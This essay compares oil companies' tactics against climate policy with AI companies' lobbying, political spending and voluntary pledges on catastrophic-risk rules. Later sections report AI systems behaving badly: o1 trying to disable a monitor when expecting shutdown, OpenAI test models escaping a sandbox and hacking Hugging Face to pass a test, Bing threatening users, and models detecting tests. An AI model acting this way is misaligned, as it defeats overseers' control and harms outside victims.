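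Even a short delay is expensive, though, because it uses up the carbon budget. Suppose the world emits 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and can emit only 800 billion more. If emissions fall in a straight line, the time available to reach zero is:

Starting now: 2 × 800 ÷ 40 = 40 years

Starting after ten more years at 40 billion tonnes: 2 × 400 ÷ 40 = 20 years

Each year of delay leaves two fewer years to cut emissions. A campaign that postponed the start by only three years would leave the world 34 years to make the cuts instead of 40, and would force more power stations to close early.

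## Which of these tactics appear in AI companies' responses to catastrophic risk

The nearest AI counterpart to the 2009 climate bill is SB 1047, which California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors, keep the ability to shut a model down and protect employees who reported dangers. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing mass deaths or comparable harm. California's legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month.

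Oil companies could leave much of their opposition to the API. AI companies and their investors took separate positions on SB 1047:

- Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, campaigned against it.
- Meta, which lets anyone download and modify its Llama models, objected that developers would have to answer for what other people did with them.
- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote that Congress should set such rules and that the bill might drive engineers out of California.
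- Anthropic, the maker of Claude, asked for large changes. After legislators made many of them, it wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.
- Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, said California should probably pass it.

A parallel with the oil industry is documented if the public record shows AI companies or their funders using the same tactic against limits meant to reduce catastrophic risk. It is plausible if the conduct is similar but evidence of the motive or the link to catastrophic risk is missing, and unsupported if nobody has produced evidence of similar conduct.

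### Demanding proof of harm first

Three months after the veto, Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand the marginal risks of AI, meaning the risks it adds to those of ordinary computer systems. He complained that the discussion still rested on "research questions and hypotheticals". His demand is reasonable for a harm such as fraud, where early cases supply the evidence, but much harder to meet for a catastrophe that has never happened. Laboratory tests can still reveal some of the danger in advance.

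Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, compare this kind of argument with the tobacco and oil industries' calls for more research. They print three quotations without names and invite readers to guess who said what. The quotations come from a cancer doctor who testified about tobacco in 1965, members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, and Fred Singer, whom Mobil quoted in its 1993 advertisement. They sound alike, but Casper and colleagues picked them for that reason, and an honest critic of a weak theory might use the same words.

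The best-known demands for evidence in the SB 1047 dispute also came from politicians. Representative Zoe Lofgren and her colleagues told Newsom there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties, and he asked in his veto message for an approach based on empirical evidence. OpenAI's main objection was about which government should legislate. Anthropic came closer to asking for proof. It wanted legislators to stop the state from suing developers before a catastrophe had occurred, and they largely agreed. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the law should punish bad results and let companies experiment. The parallel with the fossil fuel industry is therefore documented for Andreessen Horowitz but only plausible for the companies that build the most advanced models.

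Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process regulation governs how they go about it, as a nutrition label requirement does. Scientific ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a poor reason to postpone a process rule, since registration, risk assessments and incident reports would produce the missing evidence. The paper lists 15 such process measures. By its count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them by February 2025 and the United States one.

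An example shows how much proof each kind of rule needs. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 times as much as a strict rule, and the rule would halve the chance of it. The rule is worth its cost if:

Probability × 0.5 × 1,000 > 1, so probability > 0.2%

Now suppose a reporting requirement costs a hundredth as much and is a tenth as effective, so that it cuts the chance by 5%:

Probability × 0.05 × 1,000 > 0.01, so probability > 0.02%

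Both figures fall far short of proof. SB 1047 consisted mostly of process rules, so by this reasoning its opponents were asking for far more evidence than was needed to justify the bill.

Advocates of evidence-based policy reasonably reply that nobody can tell a risk of 0.2% from one of 0.002%. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are meaningless because there are no past cases to calibrate them against. If they are right, the calculation above can justify almost any rule, depending on the number someone puts in. Their objection is strongest against expensive and irreversible measures. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), ask for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policy, and they favour a registry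 and incident reports. They and Casper disagree less than the two titles suggest, though Bommasani's group did not specify what regulators should do.

Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 17 had company ties that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice-president for AI research, and the other four had co-founded technology companies. A general note about unlisted affiliations was later added to the article. The authors should have disclosed the ties, but their argument that more burdensome rules need stronger evidence is sound regardless of those ties.

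The evidence does not show that AI companies have manufactured doubt in the full sense, as Exxon did when it publicly expressed doubts that contradicted its own planners' forecast. Nobody has published comparable internal documents from an AI company, and the heads of several have themselves warned of catastrophe.

### Research that companies fund or control

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies' support for AI research with the tobacco industry's support for medicine. They asked readers to imagine a world conference on health policy where cigarette companies had paid for the event and funded many of the speakers. They found that a large majority of the computer science professors they examined had at some point worked for or received money from one of these technology companies. This overlap is less alarming than it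 would be in lung cancer research, because it partly reflects where the jobs are in computer science and much of the work has no bearing on regulation.

Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, describe how a company can shape research without faking anything. It can keep unwelcome results private, publish the favourable ones, and give money or data to academics whose methods tend to produce results that suit it. This support helps the academics' careers, so their methods spread. The academics may be sincere, as the contrarian climate scientists may have been.

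Research involving Meta has used a looser statistical standard for benefits than for harms. When researchers at Meta tested whether Facebook improved people's well-being, they accepted a benefit as significant if a result that large had less than a 10% probability of arising by chance. A later collaboration between Meta and academics examined possible harms to democracy, and found that votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6% among people who left the platform before the 2020 election. The probability of a result that large arising by chance was 1.5%, or 7.6% after the researchers corrected for the number of effects they had tested. They called the result not significant because 7.6% is above the usual 5% limit, although it would have met the 10% limit Meta had used for benefits. The correction was good practice, so the fault lies in the 10% limit.

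Most of the other evidence is also about Meta and social media. Four of its staff gave Congress documents that they said showed the company hiding research on risks to children. Meta responded that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also count more than 1,000 people whom Meta has funded, but only 472 independent academic papers that acknowledge its money. This suggests that many authors don't disclose the funding, though the comparison is rough because it compares people with papers.

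Few of the cases involve AI. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left the company in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models. She says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. The paper covered bias and energy use, not catastrophic risk. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users. Casper and colleagues say Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong. Industry influence on technology research is well documented, but it is only plausible that this influence has distorted research into catastrophic risk.

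A company's control over evidence may matter more than its grants. Outside scientists could measure carbon dioxide without Exxon's permission, but outside researchers need an AI developer's permission to study how it trained a model or what it found in private tests. Casper and colleagues add that companies have a legal incentive to avoid documenting dangers. They quote lawyers who warn businesses that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a design fault may later help the other side in court. Historians know what Exxon's scientists expected because the scientists wrote it down. If AI companies follow such advice, a lack of incriminating memos will be weak evidence that they were unaware of the dangers.

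### Costs, innovation and rival countries

The commonest arguments against AI rules closely resemble the economic arguments against climate policy. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture, the process by which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. They then read 100 news articles and marked 249 instances of these mechanisms. They also recorded the arguments that people used to justify them:

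| Argument | All 100 articles | 25 articles from the team's own collection | 75 Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation stifles innovation | 16% | 24% | 13% |
| Red tape | 15% | 28% | 11% |
| Competitiveness | 12% | 24% | 8% |
| Inconsistent rules | 7% | 12% | 5% |

National interest, which includes warnings about losing an "AI race", ranked third, between red tape and competitiveness.

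The Reuters column is the most useful because the other 25 articles came from a collection the researchers had built while discussing capture. Lobbying, for example, appeared in 40% of those articles and 3% of the Reuters ones. Labelling the articles also took a good deal of judgement. Two people read each article separately. They marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles, some of the same in 44 and none of the same in 35, and settled the differences by discussion.

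Birhane and colleagues call their study primarily descriptive and do not claim to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. The study covers all AI regulation, including privacy, copyright and competition law, so readers cannot tell from it how often anyone used these arguments against rules on catastrophic risk. The researchers also did not test whether the arguments were true, and some could be, since a rule can slow innovation just as a carbon price can close a smelter.

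*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and Leach describes how participants presented stricter regulation as anything from infeasible to anti-American. A witness's employer doesn't fully predict their testimony, though. The last hearing included a former OpenAI researcher and a former OpenAI board member, who both criticised the company.

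The fossil fuel industry's tactic of exaggerating the burden of regulation also appeared in the dispute over SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, at least among investors. Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, warned that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. The criminal penalty in the draft was for perjury (knowingly lying under oath), and legislators later removed it.

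A recent cost estimate resembles the ones the API paid for. In November 2025 the chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, calculated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expected from faster AI adoption. If that revenue were half as large, the total would be about $320 billion. The estimate relies on the association's own assumptions and does not measure the harm that state laws might prevent. Unlike O'Keefe in 1992, however, the CCIA put its own name on the estimate.

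The rivalry argument, that China will overtake the United States if American companies slow down, is the AI version of "other countries must act first". It is not obviously wrong, but a company's conduct can show whether the company believes it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the chipmaker Nvidia lobbied for months to sell its H200 chips to China, and that the Trump administration agreed in December 2025. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

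Nvidia argues that selling chips to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That may be true, but a company that wants to supply China's developers has little credibility when it cites their progress as a reason against safety rules at home. This criticism doesn't apply to Anthropic, which has supported stricter controls on chip exports. Companies across the industry are on record using rivalry with China to argue against regulation. The charge that they do so insincerely is plausible for Nvidia but unsupported for most of the others.

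### Money in the 2026 elections

In August 2025, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The network wants light national rules for AI, and its backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, started some months later and supports stricter rules. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which used Public First's own numbers for the network's spending.

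| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary in New York | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Bores had written New York's law on advanced AI, so the campaign against him is the clearest case of AI money opposing someone because he tried to regulate catastrophic risk. He lost in June, but the campaign also cost the network donations. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman, who had already given $25 million, withdrew a promise of another $25 million. The venture capitalist Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, later said he would not give again.

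Leading the Future's high success rate proves little, since it backed many candidates in safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed federal records in late October and found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Some winners may also disappoint their sponsors. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules that its funders oppose.

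The side that wanted stricter AI rules spent slightly more than its opponents, in contrast to the nine-to-one ratio in climate lobbying. Some of its money comes from the industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and the company gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections, according to Sledge. Like the utility Exelon in 2009, Anthropic may expect regulation to hurt its rivals more, but it would still be opposing delay.

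Political spending against regulation is documented for Andreessen, Brockman and other investors. OpenAI and Brockman are separate donors. Meta funds its own super PACs, which focus on state elections.

Hidden funding is harder to establish. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's investigation, reports that the network moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says breaks disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not answer Sledge's request for comment. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) cites one case in which an AI company apparently paid for an AI-written news site that attacked its critics. These reports make a parallel with the oil industry's front groups plausible, but most of the largest donors to the super PACs are publicly known.

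### Replacing state rules with national ones

California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced models, so companies that dislike them have turned to Washington, much as gas utilities turned to state legislatures to stop cities. The main federal moves so far have been:

- July 2025: the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- December 2025: President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money.
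- February 2026: the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill on AI safety plans and incident reports. The bill died in the state's senate.
- March 2026: the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- July 2026: the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. Two members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers in transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting.

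Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the Electronic Privacy Information Center's argument that only Congress can override state laws. Colorado weakened its law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits from xAI and the Justice Department. That law dealt with discrimination, not catastrophe. The Utah bill is better evidence because it covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a scale few companies reach. Its author, Doug Fiefia, is a Republican and a former Google sales manager. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that he unseated a senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote.

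AI companies have also been split on state regulation. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws. That summer, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, opposed a proposed ten-year ban on such laws, calling it too blunt. Elon Musk had supported California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, but his company xAI sued Colorado over its AI law. In May 2026, the CCIA, a tech trade group, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it.

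The case for a single national rule is stronger for AI than it was for gas pipes. A developer sells the same model in every state, and a catastrophe would not be confined to one state. At a December 2026 debate, even Fiefia said the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said that "preemption for its own sake" was not the aim, and that companies need a consistent standard.

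One test of his claim is what the industry would accept in place of state laws. The ten-year ban on those laws would have included no federal safety rule to replace them, so its supporters were asking for no rules, as the gas utilities had. A House draft of June 2026 would have blocked state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about "dangers of advanced AI". In a letter, 203 state lawmakers warned that companies would use such a freeze in court to have state measures struck down.

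The industry's position has since weakened. In November 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act, proposed changing it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, so stricter laws would stay in force. Her party will control both houses of Congress from January. Companies that mainly want uniform rules can fairly object that this version would let fifty states add requirements. They could instead seek uniformity by supporting a national law as strict as California's, which is roughly what EPIC's director, Alan Butler, recommended at the debate.

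Evidence shows that the CCIA, the Trump administration and OpenAI, in a 2025 request, pursued preemption of state safety laws. The evidence does not support the same claim about Anthropic.

### Promises that companies can withdraw

Anthropic promised in its September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

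The new condition removes much of the promise's value. Only one developer can have a significant lead at a time, so if every company adopted the same policy, at most one would be bound by it. None would be bound in a close race, when the temptation to skip precautions is greatest. Like BP's plan to cut oil output, the pledge lasted until keeping it looked expensive, and no outsider could enforce it.

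Anthropic has a better excuse than BP for weakening its promise. If it paused alone, less careful developers might take the lead, and the world might be no safer. An incumbent that cites this free rider problem while opposing a rule for everyone is arguing for delay, but Anthropic has paid for advocacy in favour of stricter rules. The weakening is documented, but the charge that Anthropic made the promise to head off regulation is therefore unsupported.

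That charge is more credible against OpenAI. In its March 2025 request, the company proposed that developers get relief from state laws in return for working voluntarily with the federal government. The oil industry kept a similar bargain private in the 2017 API document on methane. OpenAI made its proposal publicly, but it was still offering a voluntary arrangement as a substitute for binding law.

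On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (AP, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Each company agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

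Outside audits are worth having, and Casper and colleagues recommend, among other measures, that governments require them, because a company that chooses what to disclose can leave out whatever looks bad. The parallel between the accord and the cigarette makers' voluntary agreements is plausible but not established, because the accord is only a few months old and no document shows why the six companies signed it.

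The companies' response to the next bill will be better evidence. According to Lau and colleagues, the revised FRONTIER Act would add mandatory disclosure and audits for developers whose AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Companies that signed the accord have accepted outside auditors in principle. If one of them lobbies against a legal requirement for outside audits on the grounds that it signed the accord, it will be using the same tactic as the cigarette companies.

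## Where the comparison between oil companies and AI companies fails

Unlike oil companies, which played down the danger of their product, several AI companies announce the danger of theirs. Exxon told employees in its staff magazines that computer models of the climate were "not a trustworthy prophet of imminent global disaster". Akselrad and Proctor did not find the phrase "climate science" once in about 1,800 fossil fuel industry magazines. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies publicly warned that AI might advance beyond people's ability to control it, and two of their employers endorsed the warning.

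### Companies that announce the danger

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), says that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down together. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

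A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Gold (2026) reported in CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI agreed with potentially pacing AI development and that Anthropic was "glad to see broad agreement". Meta declined to comment.

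The blogger thezvi, who strongly supports the letter, points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories asked for preparation rather than an immediate slowdown. They also left out the worst dangers, which made it easier for doubters to sign. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned response to a panicked one.

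Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further that September: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check its training and safety practices and report incidents.
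2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but he insisted that China must not overtake the United States and its allies in the meantime. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match that commitment, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk endorsed the general idea. He doubted that research would slow, but thought companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

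OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, according to Reuters. This is compatible with its earlier request for relief from state laws, because national rules can replace stricter state ones.

ETV Bharat reported in mid-September that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had implied the industry did not need to slow down together, and had cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. The oil industry also preferred voluntary action, but a company that actually delays a product makes a sacrifice.

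Most of these statements have required little of the companies so far. ExxonMobil endorsed a carbon tax for years without paying one, and an AI company can likewise endorse a slowdown that depends on the US and Chinese governments. But the warnings could still hurt the companies in court. ExxonMobil had a legal reason to prefer the vague word "risk", since a plainer admission might have encouraged lawsuits. If an AI system causes a disaster, lawyers will be able to quote its developer's own forecasts to the jury.

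### The dispute over motive

Kayser-Bril, who writes for the research group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the warnings of extinction are themselves a way to avoid regulation. By his account, politicians in early 2023 were worried about discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. He says the warnings made those harms look small and implied that only the developers could control what they had built. Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, the same month Musk set up xAI, and Kayser-Bril points out that none of them observed it.

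The Act fits this theory badly. The European Commission's 2021 draft had no special duties for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT. The final 2024 law includes them, and the strictest apply to the most powerful models. Concern about large dangers probably helped add rules for the biggest developers, and the law still covers discrimination and deepfakes. France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the new duties with codes of conduct, but they argued mainly that binding rules would hold back European companies. Kayser-Bril also concedes that executives probably didn't plan the strategy together.

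In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue more carefully, examining how safety work affects a company's legal position, whatever the work's purpose. Companies describe their safety tests as rigorous enough for self-regulation through voluntary commitments, in which a developer promises extra precautions if a model reaches a certain capability level. But OpenAI in 2023 and Anthropic in 2024 also called the science of testing "nascent", and Anthropic gave this as a reason not to pass overly prescriptive laws too early.

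A company can revise its own policy in a week if a test turns out to be useless, while a legislature may need years. That is a good reason to leave the details of tests out of a statute, but not to let companies skip testing. Yew and Judge do not claim that the safety techniques don't work, so their argument allows for executives who are sincerely worried and also prefer to regulate themselves.

Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei called for a slower race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Whether a slowdown would protect that lead depends on how it worked. A limit on only the most capable models would give slower companies time to catch up, while a fixed cost would favour the leader. For example, a mandatory $10 million audit would equal 0.02% of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion and 10% for one that brings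 in $100 million.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies warned in a letter of a "limited window" to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, and asked for more government investment. *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*, by the consumer group Public Citizen, calls this hypocritical, arguing that a threat serious enough for urgent government action is serious enough for binding rules. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes how hard much of the industry fought the narrow requirements of SB 1047. The charge of hypocrisy is hard to dispute where a signatory has lobbied against binding rules, but hypocrisy would not make the warning false.

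If fear of extinction were good for business, the largest technology companies should have been its keenest promoters. Until recently most of their leaders dismissed it:

- Zuckerberg was asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and answered "more hysterical".
- Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018.
- Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon.
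- Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips for training AI and so has perhaps gained more than anyone from the boom, compared the technology to a microwave oven in 2023.

Some founders also warned about AI before they had a company to promote. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, Altman wrote that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded.

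Amodei's record is good evidence that he is sincere, but Altman's is harder to interpret. In November 2023, when OpenAI had become a very valuable company, Altman said he did not think "we're all going to go extinct", and he called for pacing again only after OpenAI's own models had attacked someone. He may have changed his mind as the evidence changed, or he may have warned of danger when OpenAI needed idealistic researchers and donors and offered reassurance when it needed customers.

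A sincere executive can still demand a great deal of proof. In January 2026 Amodei criticised people who "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them". In reply, thezvi complained in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei wanted people to take the danger seriously as long as nobody proposed anything too burdensome. Eight months later Amodei himself proposed a slowdown.

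### What scientists agree on

A more important difference is in the evidence. In 1859 the Irish physicist John Tyndall showed in a laboratory that carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and in 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated how much the planet would warm if the amount in the air doubled. His answer of 5 to 6°C was too high, but measurements of rising carbon dioxide and temperatures had already begun to confirm the predicted warming when Mobil called the science too uncertain in 1997.

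Nobody has an equivalent equation for AI. The argument that people will lose control of it has several steps, and experts disagree about each one. Suppose two researchers estimate the chance that companies build AI better than people at almost everything, the chance that such a system then pursues aims its developers did not intend, and the chance that people then fail to stop it before it does irreversible harm:

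Worried researcher: 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 34%

Sceptical researcher: 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.6%

Their final estimates differ by a factor of more than fifty, although neither has lied or ignored a measurement. Real experts differ even more. Field (2025) cites two examples in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who long worked at Meta, puts it at effectively zero.

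Field surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in AI. Of these, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated", but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which are consistent because a danger can be overstated and still deserve attention. Respondents tended to fall into two camps, one that saw future AI as a controllable tool and one that expected it to resist control.

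The survey is small. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied, probably including a disproportionate number with strong opinions. Only about ten were safety researchers. The least worried respondents knew the fewest terms from AI safety research, and Field suggested that better explanations might help. That may be so, but people who worry about a danger are also more likely to read about it, and knowing a subject's terms doesn't show that its claims are true.

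A much larger survey by the research group AI Impacts found that roughly 40% of AI researchers saw more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. This figure isn't directly comparable to the about 97% of climate scientists who agree that people are warming the planet, because climate scientists disagree much more about the chance of a climate catastrophe. AI researchers mostly lack a similar underlying fact on which they all agree.

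Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that some experts thought such dangers were decades away, while others expected society-wide harm within months. Opinion may have changed since then. In Field's survey, 42% of respondents thought human-level AI was too distant to worry about, but they answered before the Hugging Face attack.

Supran and Oreskes did not count doubt against ExxonMobil if it was reasonable at the time. By the same standard, public doubt about catastrophic AI risk today is within the range of honest scientific opinion and is not in itself manufactured.

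### What AI companies publish and what outsiders cannot check

AI developers usually publish a system card with a new model, a document that describes the model and the results of safety tests. Some of the results are alarming. OpenAI reported that its o1 model tried to switch off a monitoring mechanism in 5% of tests in which researchers led it to expect a shutdown. Bommasani and colleagues also quote these disclosures from 2025:

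- OpenAI wrote in April that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats.
- Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The safeguards were for models that could help people with basic technical training to obtain weapons of mass destruction.
- Google wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for assisting serious cyberattacks.

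This is a real difference, because Exxon kept its 1982 forecast private. But critics objected mainly that ExxonMobil's advertisements contradicted its scientists, so the equivalent test for an AI company is whether what it tells politicians contradicts its system cards. OpenAI first made its statement about biological threats in February 2025, and in March it asked the White House for relief from state AI laws. Lobbying against rules for a danger the company has just reported is hard to defend, but it is not the same as denying the danger, which Mobil did.

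Outsiders must also take much of the published information on trust, because the developer runs most of the tests and decides what to publish. Anthropic removed passages from its August 2026 risk report before publishing it. This is sensible if the passages would help someone build a weapon, but readers cannot tell what is missing. Yew and Judge report that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, often keeps its results private too. Even a system card written honestly may understate a danger, since models can often detect that someone is testing them.

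In 2024, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on how much they tell the public, gave them an average score of 47% for information about risks, 31% for what they do to reduce those risks, and 15% for the effects of their models once people use them. These scores are two years old, but they show that companies were more willing to describe risks than to explain what they were doing about them.

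Incident reports have a similar weakness. OpenAI published an account of how its models exploited a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, apparently in search of answers to a test. But Hugging Face had announced the break-in four days before OpenAI traced it to its own models, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the incident secret. The public cannot know how often similar incidents happen inside a company when there is no outside victim.

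### Calling sceptics merchants of doubt

Field compares doubt about AI risk with the doubt about climate science that delayed policy, though he adds that undue alarm can also do harm. Others go further and accuse the sceptics of manufacturing doubt. To support that charge, they need evidence of hidden knowledge or funding, like the files that exposed the cigarette and oil companies.

The investor Marc Andreessen is an obvious target for the comparison, because he has a large financial interest and has spent heavily against regulation. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his reasoning. He considers the extinction claim extraordinary and untestable. He also thinks it contradicts itself, because it describes machines clever enough to destroy the world but foolish enough to follow a badly written instruction. The Hugging Face attack is a good answer to this last point, because the same models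 that broke through serious defences did so to pass a test. But Andreessen made his bad argument openly, under his own name. Nobody has shown that he privately believes the opposite, and as an investor he probably has less access to test results than the developers do.

The sceptics also come from opposing camps. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) names both Timnit Gebru and Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs. Both thought that talk of extinction distracted from present problems. Meta had an interest in that view, but Gebru has spent years fiercely criticising companies like Meta. If the term "merchants of doubt" covers both of them, it no longer describes an industry campaign.

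If funding alone were enough to discredit sceptics, it would also discredit many researchers who warn of catastrophe, because they work for AI companies or receive grants from donors who already consider the danger serious. Financial interest is not enough to prove bad faith by a sceptic or by Amodei, so critics who call his warnings a sales technique need the same kind of evidence as those who accuse sceptics.

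The comparison with Exxon would be fair if a leaked memo showed that a company's tests had found a serious danger while its lobbyists were telling legislators there was none. Until someone finds such a document, it is better to answer the sceptics' arguments, some of which are weak enough to refute without discussing who pays the sceptics.

### Whether outside assessment would have stopped the oil companies

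Governor Newsom requested the California report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. In it, Bommasani and colleagues say they do not mean to liken AI companies' motives to those of oil companies. They use the fossil fuel case to support a policy of "trust but verify", in which companies disclose what they know about their products' dangers and independent assessors check those disclosures. They think third-party assessment could have helped policymakers make better decisions about the climate.

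They get some of the history wrong. They write that Exxon's researchers modelled warming with "63%-83% accuracy", but those figures are the share of projections that proved consistent with observations. They also call the energy companies' internal evidence conclusive, which overstates how certain Exxon's scientists were.

Their lesson also fits the oil industry less well than they suggest. They note that the companies' findings matched independent academic projections. Governments already had outside climate assessments, from the US National Academy of Sciences in 1979 and the IPCC starting in 1990. An auditor inside Exxon would have told Congress little about carbon dioxide that lawmakers could not read elsewhere.

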